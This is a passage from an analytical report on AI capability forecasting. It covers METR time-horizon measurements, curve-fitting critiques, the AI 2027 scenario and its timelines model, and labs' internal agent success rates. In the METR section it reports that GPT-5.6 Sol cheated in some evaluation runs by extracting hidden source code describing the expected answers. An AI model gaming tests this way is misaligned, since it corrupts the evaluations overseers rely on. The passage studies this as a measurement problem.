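The speed-up since 2024 may also be temporary. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* compares recent growth of about tenfold a year with about threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It bases this forecast on how fast developers can expand reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers. Developers began spending on it from a low base, so they could expand it much faster than their total computing budgets. Once it takes up a large share of those budgets, it can only grow about as fast as they do.

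By the spring of 2026 METR was running out of hard tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 long software engineering tasks at least once. Because it failed so few, METR could not estimate the upper limit of its ability precisely, and the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. According to Lee, METR's David Rein stressed on Twitter that the estimate was very noisy. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* puts the model's time horizon at roughly 16 hours.

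Cheating then made the estimates even less certain. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated in some runs, for instance by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. *The Automated Understudy*, from Notes from the Circus, compares METR's three estimates of the model's time horizon: about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, about 71 hours if METR discarded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement. The spread from 11 to 270 hours is about four and a half doublings, or more than a year and a half of progress at the 4.3-month rate.

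Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. A commenter on the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat* says that METR's human timings, though incomplete, took several researcher-years to collect. The commenter expects cost to grow exponentially with task length and validity to decline, because most work that takes a person more than 16 hours is not self-contained.

METR nevertheless published an update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update adds tasks far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*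 (2026).

### What the 2025 line predicted

When METR published its first chart in March 2025, the leading model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about one hour. If the horizon doubled every seven months from there, it would reach two hours by late September 2025, four by late April 2026 and eight by late November 2026. The table compares these projections with METR's later measurements.

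| Model | Seven-month line | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 1.7 hours | 2.3 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 3 hours | no estimate | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (measured May 2026) | about 4 hours | no estimate | about 16 hours |

The new tasks account for little of the gap. They raised the starting point, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon, only from 56 to 60 minutes, and Opus 4.5 was already at twice the predicted level on the original tasks. That single estimate is weak evidence, because its confidence interval ran from under two hours to over 21. But the interval for Opus 4.6 begins at five hours, well above the line, and even the lowest of the June estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol exceeds the eight hours that the line predicted for November. So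 the extrapolation was too low by a factor of about four after little more than a year. The extrapolation from Anthropic's revenue missed by about the same factor in the other direction after five months.

Small differences in the doubling time produce large differences in the horizon after several years. Suppose a system starts with a horizon of 40 hours, or one working week. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it doubles 8.6 times in five years and grows by a factor of about 380. The system could then complete tasks that take a person about 15,000 hours, or seven and a half working years. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, METR's figure for models since 2024 on its original tasks, it doubles 16.7 times in the same period and grows by a factor of about 100,000. The tasks would then take a person more than 2,000 working years.

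It is hard to say what a task of that size would be. No one could time a person doing it, and METR requires that a task not split easily into independent pieces, so only the parts of building a city that depend on earlier parts would count. Long before the five years were over, the task lengths on the vertical axis would no longer correspond to anything people have been observed to do.

Even the existing data are consistent with different curves, and the post *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits several of them. A straight line on the logarithmic scale reaches a horizon of one month in September 2028, and a quadratic reaches it in November 2027. For a horizon of 125 years, the dates are July 2032 and December 2029. Both curves imply very fast progress, but their dates differ by ten months for the shorter horizon and about two and a half years for the longer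 one.

### An S-curve through the same points

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) of the University of Pennsylvania fitted a logistic curve, which eventually levels off, to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models by release date, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they wrote. They aim to show that a plateau is a plausible reading of the data and that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, though they don't claim to have shown that progress is ending.

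They also propose a model with two parts. One S-curve describes the base model, which learns from large amounts of text, and the other describes "reasoning", the training that teaches a model to work through a problem step by step. OpenAI introduced it with o1-preview in September 2024. Overall ability is the base ability multiplied by a factor that grows with reasoning. For comparison, Ge and colleagues replace the two S-curves with exponentials, and then with flexible curves called splines. They report the mean squared error of each fit, that is, the average of the squared gaps between fitted and measured horizons:

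| Fitted curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Two-part model with S-curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two-part model with splines | 512 |
| Two-part model with exponentials | 2,875 |

METR's horizons are in minutes, so the typical miss is about 5 minutes for the single S-curve and 18 for METR's exponential. But the last row is a reason not to give this difference much weight. The two-part exponential model becomes METR's exponential when its reasoning part is set to zero, so it could not have done eight times worse than METR's exponential if it had been fitted to minimise this error. It was fitted to predict successes and failures on individual tasks. The errors therefore partly reflect what each model was fitted to do, and Ge and colleagues themselves say that the comparison isn't fair.

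The single S-curve has the advantage because it is the only curve fitted to minimise the quantity in the table. METR's line minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Suppose a curve gives 30 seconds for an early model whose horizon is 3 seconds, and is 10 percent too high for a recent model whose horizon is 173 minutes. The squared errors are 0.2 and about 300 in raw minutes, but 5.3 and 0.009 in natural logarithms, so the tenfold miss hardly counts in the first case and the 10 percent miss hardly counts in the second. A fit in raw minutes is in effect a fit to the last few models, and it discards most of the evidence about whether growth has been by a constant factor. A fit in logarithms uses the whole record, but it can overlook a recent slowdown.

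We can now check the single S-curve's prediction. METR's estimates for o3, from April 2025, and Grok 4, from July, were 94 and 109 minutes, so the curve must have been at about 100 minutes at its inflection point in early June. Its ceiling is twice that, about 200 minutes, or a little over three hours. In December 2025, before the paper appeared, METR had published an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, though its interval was wide enough to include the ceiling. The interval for Opus 4.6 does not include it, and by May 2026 the best measurement was about five times the ceiling.

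The two-part model has fared better, though not well. It puts the inflection point for base models in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. Its projection stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026, then flattens. A trend line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet that doubles every seven months reaches only about five hours by then, so measured horizons had exceeded the model's projection before the predicted slowdown. November's finding of continued exponential improvement also counts against a plateau beginning in July, although METR had changed the tasks again.

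Behind the two-part model is a theorem that deserves attention even if the fit failed. Ge and colleagues consider an ability that is the product of k S-curves, each with a ceiling of 1 and with inflection points spaced evenly in time:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here x is time, σ is the logistic function and α, the spacing, is at least 2. Long before its inflection point, each factor is close to an exponential, e^(x − iα). Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so at first the product grows like e^(kx). Once a factor has passed its inflection point, it is close to 1 and adds little further growth. With three factors, the product grows like e^(3x) at first, then roughly like e^(2x) between the first and second inflection points and e^x between the second and third. By the theorem, the product is between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling after the last inflection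 point.

This explains how a run of separate technologies, each of which levels off, can look like a single exponential. It also implies that, with a fixed set of technologies, the line on a logarithmic chart should flatten as each one matures. METR's line has instead become steeper since 2024. Ge and colleagues can attribute this to the arrival of reasoning, a new factor, but their forecast then depends on how many more factors will arrive. They acknowledge this and leave the question to people who know the technology. METR rejects the logistic fit for a related reason. When growth has not visibly slowed, small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings, as they can for any S-curve fitted to early data.

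### Whether an hour always means the same

Nguyen and Fithian ask whether each doubling of METR's time horizon represents an equal gain in ability. METR's fit assumes that every doubling of a task's length makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. They drop this assumption and estimate from the data how difficulty rises with human time, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They find that difficulty rises fairly steadily at most lengths but hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is not much harder for an AI than one that takes three.

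So moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look the same on the chart. The correction matters most for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fall outside METR's published intervals. Nguyen and Fithian tested their method on groups of tasks left out of the fit, and it predicted success better than the standard method on all 12 of their measures.

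None of this overturns the exponential trend, which Nguyen and Fithian say explicitly they do not challenge. Their model estimates each AI's general ability and the difficulty of the tasks from the same set of results. After rescaling, the ability scores are almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons are. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of rising ability than of the length of tasks AI can complete. If so, it supports the view that AI keeps improving at a steady rate, but is less useful for predicting when AI will manage a month-long project. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising steadily with length beyond the present tasks. It could level off again or rise steeply.

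A more radical objection is that ability has no natural unit, so whether progress looks exponential depends as much on the choice of axis as on the progress itself. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a person whose chance of beating you at a maths test rises from 50 to 73 to 88 percent. Those steps are equal on the logistic scale, but the person did not necessarily gain the same amount of mathematical ability each time. The post adds that both METR's horizons and Epoch AI's capability index sped up in 2024, and that a flaw common to both measures might explain this. Agreement between the two charts is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Still, whatever the right unit is, a system that used to fail at four-hour programming tasks and now completes most of them has become more useful to anyone who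 has such tasks.

### Realistic tasks, human timers and the 50 percent bar

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. Some of his three main objections weaken the case for the trend more than others.

One criticism is about the people whose times define the scale, whom Witkin calls an "exceedingly small, biased sample". The people METR timed are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR accepts that its times are probably too long, because outsiders have to learn things that people already working on the project know. But an error of the same proportion on every task shifts the whole line without changing its slope. If insiders needed only a fifth of the measured time, every horizon would shrink to a fifth,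 and with a 4.3-month doubling time, AI would reach any given horizon about ten months later.

The complaint has more force if the error grows with the length of the task, as it might if background knowledge matters more on long projects. METR has too few timings of long tasks to settle this. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that noise in the human times may have inflated the best models' 50 percent horizons, which should perhaps be 30 percent lower, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60 percent. If horizons double every 4.3 months, a 30 percent cut equals about two months of progress and a 60 percent cut nearly six.

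A small number of tasks can also distort the estimate for a single model. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at almost 60 percent of tasks between one and two hours long, yet METR put its 50 percent horizon at 59 minutes. The model had failed every task between two and four hours long, which pulled the fitted curve down. That range seems to have included only six tasks, most of them cybersecurity contests. A developer who trained a model on such contests could have raised its horizon considerably. However, the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet barely changed when METR enlarged its set of tasks.

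Witkin objects that a 50 percent success rate is a low bar and that the 80 percent chart shows much shorter tasks. METR answers that both horizons have grown at similar rates. If so, the 80 percent horizon follows the same path as the 50 percent horizon after a delay. For Opus 4.5, the 50 percent horizon was about 11 times as long as the 80 percent horizon. That is a gap of 3.4 doublings, which would take about 15 months at a 4.3-month doubling time. A delay that long matters to an employer planning next year's hiring but makes little difference to a forecast for 2035.

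The 80 percent horizon is also much harder to pin down. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* considers two definitions, an 80 percent chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length and an 80 percent chance on a task picked at random. The second gives a lower figure because some tasks are far harder than others of the same length. According to a reply to the post from METR's side, the post's analysis gave about 110 minutes by the first definition and 5 minutes by the second for what was probably Opus 4.5, while METR's own figure was 42 minutes. The reply says that METR's method is closer to the second definition, and its writer was unsure why the post's figure for that definition was so low.

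A user also cannot make up for a 50 percent success rate just by running the agent again. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if runs were independent, about 60 percent of the sets of runs on the same task would be all successes or all failures. The actual share is 83 percent. An agent that fails at a task once will probably fail at it again, so someone has to notice the failure and take over.

The third complaint, that the tasks are unrealistic, is the hardest to answer, and Witkin can cite METR's own paper in support. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for value judgements. The agent doesn't have to coordinate or compete with anyone, seldom has to conserve a limited resource and rarely faces serious consequences for a mistake. Lee adds that in real workplaces it may be unclear what needs doing, and colleagues may disagree about whether somebody has done it well.

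The agents METR tested did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. In some fields the measure does not work. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that the time humans need for a task was a poor predictor of AI success in understanding videos, and a separate study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

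Companies' own data support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents had a 46 percent success rate in October on internal research tasks of two to four hours, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real work. An organisation that handed two days of an employee's work to AI because of a 16-hour horizon would be disappointed. But this is mainly a problem for the second link in the displacement argument, from benchmarks to real work. The chart can greatly overstate what AI can do in real work and still correctly show steady improvement on the tasks it covers.

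In its November update, METR tried to measure some of what the older tasks left out. It had begun doing so in September, when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget and a set of conceptual arguments to rate (METR, 2026). For the November update, it asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its own researchers then scored. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

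These results are weak but improving. METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas the best models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Developers have found it easier to train models for coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, than for choices such as which research direction to pursue, where success may take months to recognise. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. A move from one verbal grade to the next shows improvement but gives no doubling time, so nobody can extrapolate it to 2030.

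## AI 2027 and earlier dated forecasts

Some forecasters assign dates and probabilities to particular achievements instead of extrapolating a trend, and many of those dates have passed. The early forecasts about mathematics were far too cautious, while progress was at first slower than *AI 2027* predicted on most of what its authors could measure.

### Mathematics forecasts that were too low

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The best system at the time solved 6.9 percent of them. The forecasters' central prediction was 12.7 percent by June 2022 and 52 percent by June 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly fast. At the end of June 2022 Google announced that its Minerva model had scored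 50.3 percent, nearly the score the forecasters had predicted for three years later.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament whether an AI would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, gave it a 2.3 percent chance, and specialists gave it 8.6 percent. The typical member of either group did not expect it before 2030. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Even two prominent writers on AI risk who worried about very fast progress had given low odds. Paul Christiano gave a gold by 2025 an 8 percent chance, and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent.

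By 2026 winning Olympiad gold was no longer a demanding test for AI. AFP reported in July that systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had scored 100 percent at that year's contest. AI then began to settle questions that professional mathematicians had been unable to answer. In October OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, along with a computer-checked version. In December it followed with a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, as GeekRadar reported.

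### "Hitting a wall"

The best-known sceptical forecast of the period was "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", an essay published in March 2022 by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry. Deep learning is the method of training large neural networks that underlies all the systems above. Marcus suggested that giving it more data and computing power might already be bringing diminishing returns. The title was wrong as a forecast that progress would stall, since Minerva appeared less than four months later and GPT-4 within about a year.

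Marcus says he never predicted a general halt. He says he meant that scale alone would not fix certain weaknesses, such as invented facts and unreliable reasoning, and that developers would have to combine neural networks with software that follows explicit rules. Some evidence still supports this, since models continue to make things up and many of the strongest mathematical results relied on proof-checking software. But the essay gave no date or measure, so almost any result is compatible with the narrower claim. His later bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, is much easier to score. Marcus wagered that AI would not be able to do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027.

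### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about an imaginary American company called OpenBrain. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. In the story, clumsy AI agents come onto the market in mid-2025. OpenBrain automates much of its coding during 2026, and by the end of that year AI makes the company's software research 1.9 times as fast. A superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, and AI systems then improve their successors so quickly that superintelligence follows within the year. In one ending OpenBrain slows down and people survive, and in the other AI wipes out humanity by 2030.

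The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for this, but they did not think it was more likely than not to happen by then. They also gave a lot of probability to much later dates, so their medians were somewhat later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the authors, describes a trade-off between plausibility and detail. A vague story is more likely to come true, but a detailed one gives people something specific to examine. So whether one detail comes true is not enough to confirm or refute the scenario.

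### A model that reaches infinity

*AI 2027* supports its story with a model of when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), by a pseudonymous computational physicist, gives the fullest account of how the model works.

The simpler of its two methods starts from METR's 80 percent time horizon, which stood at 15 minutes in early 2025, and extends it until it passes a threshold. Lifland set the threshold at ten years and his fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic at a month and a half. They gave roughly 40 percent probability to exponential growth with a doubling time of 4.5 months, and another 40 percent to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last (here, 10 percent less).

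The first doubling then takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.65. If the doublings never stop, the number of months they take altogether is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45.

The sum has infinitely many terms, but they shrink fast enough for the total to be finite. The horizon therefore passes any given length before the 45 months are up. The first n doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months. The table compares this schedule with a steady doubling time, counting 2,000 hours as a working year.

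| Doublings | Time horizon | Months if each doubling is 10% shorter | Months if doubling time is steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 hour | 8.6 | 9 |
| 10 | 256 hours | 29 | 45 |
| 20 | 131 working years | 40 | 90 |
| 30 | 134,000 working years | 43 | 135 |
| No limit | No limit | 45 | Never |

The exponential and superexponential curves are almost the same for the first nine months. Later, the choice of threshold hardly matters on the superexponential curve. Lifland's threshold of ten working years is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's month and a half, yet the curve passes it only eight months later, after 37 months rather than 29. With a steady doubling time, the gap would be 28 months. As titotal points out, the starting point doesn't affect when the superexponential curve reaches infinity, so a system that began with a horizon of one nanosecond would get there on the same day as one that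 began with 15 minutes.

The model also assumes that AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. It applies this speedup to every curve, so even the one labelled "exponential" grows faster than an exponential.

### The critique and the reply

titotal accepts that a curve which eventually breaks down can still be a fair approximation for a few years, and the modellers did stop using theirs once it reached the threshold. The complaint is that they had little reason to choose this particular curve. They treated the 10 percent as certain, although few other numbers in the model mattered as much. They argued that going from week-long to year-long tasks might take fewer new skills than going from hour-long to week-long ones, but they had no measurements of this. They also pointed out that the trend had recently become steeper, which many other curves would explain equally well. To show how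 little the data settled, titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's record. Both fitted well, but one reached infinity by 2030 and the other only a few months.

Other criticisms were about how the model worked. titotal ran the model's formula for AI-assisted research backwards and found it implied that progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022. Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools added only 3 to 30 percent. In the more elaborate method, the forecasters described fitting a curve to scores on a research benchmark, but the simulation used dates they had chosen themselves. A graph they had shared as their prediction also did not come from the model.

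Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments. They conceded several errors, including the graph, and paid titotal a $500 reward. They defended their use of judgement by saying that nobody yet has data on some of the most important factors. They also argued that doublings should get easier as tasks become very long, since moving from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks seems easier than moving from one-day to ten-day tasks. Without that assumption, they said, the model still gave a probability above 10 percent that superhuman coders would arrive by the end of 2027. They called it the least bad model available and challenged critics to build a better one. One commenter wondered what people should base decisions on instead. Another answered that a bad model can be worse than none, and cited the economist Paul Samuelson's forecasts that Soviet output would overtake America's.

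AI Futures Project published a fuller reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, in December 2025. With Lifland's parameters, the simpler method's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029 once all the errors found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, were corrected. According to the *Response*, titotal's main correction alone would have added about nine months, a large change for a model whose headline date was only two years away. The exercise was useful for showing what the authors' guesses implied, but it could not make those guesses more likely to be right.

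Measured time horizons have since grown faster than METR's original trend of doubling every seven months. This suggests some kind of speed-up, but it may have been a single step to a faster exponential, one of six possible curves that titotal drew in 2025.

### How the authors graded themselves

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compares the group's predictions for 2025 with what happened. The table combines some of its results with later ones.

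| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company in late 2025 | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| $500 billion valuation for the leading company in June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |
| $55 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company in 2026 | About $81 billion by the end of October (Anthropic) |
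| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |

They concluded that the quantities they could measure had progressed at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The scenario had placed the run from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027, between 21 and 33 months after April 2025. At 65 percent of the pace, it would fall between 32 and 51 months after that date, from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly, so they moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

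The 65 percent depends on several choices about scoring. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so the authors averaged categories instead of single predictions. Averaging the single predictions would have given 75 percent. METR's 80 percent horizon was growing at 1.04 times the predicted pace if the prediction is taken from a typical run of the model, but at 0.66 times if it is taken from the faulty graph. The worst result was on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up research or coding. The authors estimated that uplift had made only 17 percent of the predicted progress, partly because they had lowered their estimate of the starting level.

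By August they had raised the overall figure to between 70 and 90 percent. However, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* mentions that they had dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been badly wrong. Some of the apparent catching up may therefore come from this change.

### Later dates, then earlier ones

The authors moved their expected dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. They also changed their milestones. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same test for the whole research staff, which is harder.

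| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The 2025 delay to the forecast followed the corrections to the model and the slow benchmark results. A METR trial had also found that early-2025 AI tools made experienced programmers slower. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian, presented the new dates as a change of mind, with superintelligence now expected in 2034. It also quoted Marcus calling the scenario a work of fiction.

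By April the forecasters had new time-horizon results. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists a revised set of METR tasks, strong results from new models and the rapid growth of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which reached $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, he also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one. At a four-month doubling time, the lower requirement alone brings his forecast date for an automated coder forward by about six months, a third of his total shift.

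In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that extrapolating time horizons has "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate coding uplift (the speed-up, u), assuming that u − 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months for u − 1. On these estimates, u − 1 would have to rise from 1 to 19, which would take log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

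This method has a clearer endpoint than the old one, but a much vaguer starting point. Anthropic's staff had reported an average uplift of 4, whereas a METR study had found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low. With the other estimates unchanged, the method gives a date of autumn 2027 if current uplift is 4 and spring 2030 if it is 1.04.

Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, gave him nearly the same date. The agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because he supplied the key estimates for all three. The authors also say they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

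The November revision came after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly thanks to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put uplift five months ahead of the scenario's schedule. Uplift had been the measure furthest behind in February, but it was now the main reason to think the scenario was coming true. The change reflects both faster progress and how poorly anyone can measure uplift.

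The result was also unlikely under the authors' model. Three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. When the authors kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. When an observation is this unlikely under a model, the model may well be wrong, and the simulations that happen to match the observation are not an especially safe guide to what comes next. The authors looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion.

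They now also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's report covers only progress in AI research. Automating all other expert work may require data that AI companies would have to collect in the outside world, and the report contains no evidence about how long that would take. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, expects very rapid progress but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He warns that small differences in acceleration can shift such dates dramatically.

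### Capability, speed and social effects

The scenario's forecasts of capability have held up best. It correctly predicted unreliable agents in 2025 and widespread coding automation in early 2026. How close the systems are to the predicted task lengths depends on the tasks. A typical run of the original model that fits the story has an 80 percent horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. Naam estimates, from company data on real research work, that the actual figure is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* finds that the 50 percent horizon on software tasks whose results are easy to check is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of only 4. The scenario may therefore have been too cautious about checkable work, though it was far too optimistic about everyday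 research.

The scenario predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025, but it was much closer than most people would have guessed at the time. Its central claim about speed, that AI research will accelerate enough to produce superintelligence within months of automated coding, has not yet been tested, but will be in 2027 if the November forecasts are right.

The predictions about social effects were the weakest part of AI 2027. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* names the public's attention to AI as the biggest error, though the authors suspect that the survey they used was a poor measure. They also found that leading companies had not reached the level of security in the scenario, and that China had not reorganised its industry around a single national effort. Kokotajlo has also acknowledged that AI propaganda, which featured in a scenario he wrote in 2021, has been less effective than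 he feared. The revenue forecast was more accurate, but revenue measures only what customers will pay. Some of the authors have since signed a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect social change to lag well behind capability.

### From short forecasts to long ones

AI forecasters have sometimes been too bold and sometimes too cautious. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses an AI Digest survey in which the same group made both mistakes. Respondents expected a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the result was 81 percent. They also expected only about half the revenue that AI companies earned. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions for the following year, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025.

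The famous failed forecasts are a biased sample, because people remember a 2.3 percent forecast when the event happens and forget the many forecasts that were right. The MATH and Olympiad forecasts are also not independent, because both concerned mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and one unexpected advance in training could make both too low. Treating them as two separate proofs that experts underestimate AI counts much of the same evidence twice.

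Nearly all of these forecasts also extended at most four years ahead. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario extended five, and it correctly predicted export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million, but its success is one reason people know about it. A good record over one to five years is some reason to listen to a forecaster about 2028. It is a much weaker reason to listen to them about 2045, because by then an error in the assumed growth rate will have compounded for two decades, and obstacles that no current benchmark measures may have become important.

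Longer-range forecasts have been unstable. Sarma and colleagues note that between two surveys conducted a year apart, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years closer, and their median date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years closer. They conclude that the field has too few resolved forecasts to calibrate its methods. They recommend that governments use scenarios like these to prepare for several possible futures, as military planners do, without committing to any one date.

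## AI research inside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Many forecasts for 2027 depend on how much AI already helps with AI research, which outsiders had little way to check before the autumn of 2026. Since then, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published figures on their own work, and Anthropic has let METR examine its internal data. This evidence helps test the displacement argument's assumptions that gains on benchmarks carry over to real work and that the capability trend can continue or even speed itself up. AI companies are a favourable place to test the first assumption, because nearly all their work happens on computers and their staff know the tools unusually well. If agents struggle there, they will probably struggle in most other offices too.

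### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

In September 2026 OpenAI described how it measures the success of its coding agents. It groups the tasks that researchers give them by how long a person would probably need, and an AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded. Tasks with an uncertain outcome don't count. In its November update, OpenAI reported that agents working alone completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23 percent in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, their success rate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

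Success rates also varied widely by type of work. OpenAI reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of requests to monitor a training run, 35 percent of requests to launch one, and 25 percent of requests to write code for the systems that run finished models. A Russian summary, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), also gives rates of 72 percent for answering technical questions and 29 percent for building the environments in which models are trained and tested.

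OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. If half of all requests are for monitoring and half are for the code that runs finished models, the overall success rate is 52 percent. If researchers come to trust the agents and send three coding requests for every monitoring request, the rate falls to 38.5 percent, even though the agents are no worse. The rate can also rise without the agents improving, if researchers learn which requests to avoid.

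### The time horizon implied by OpenAI's data

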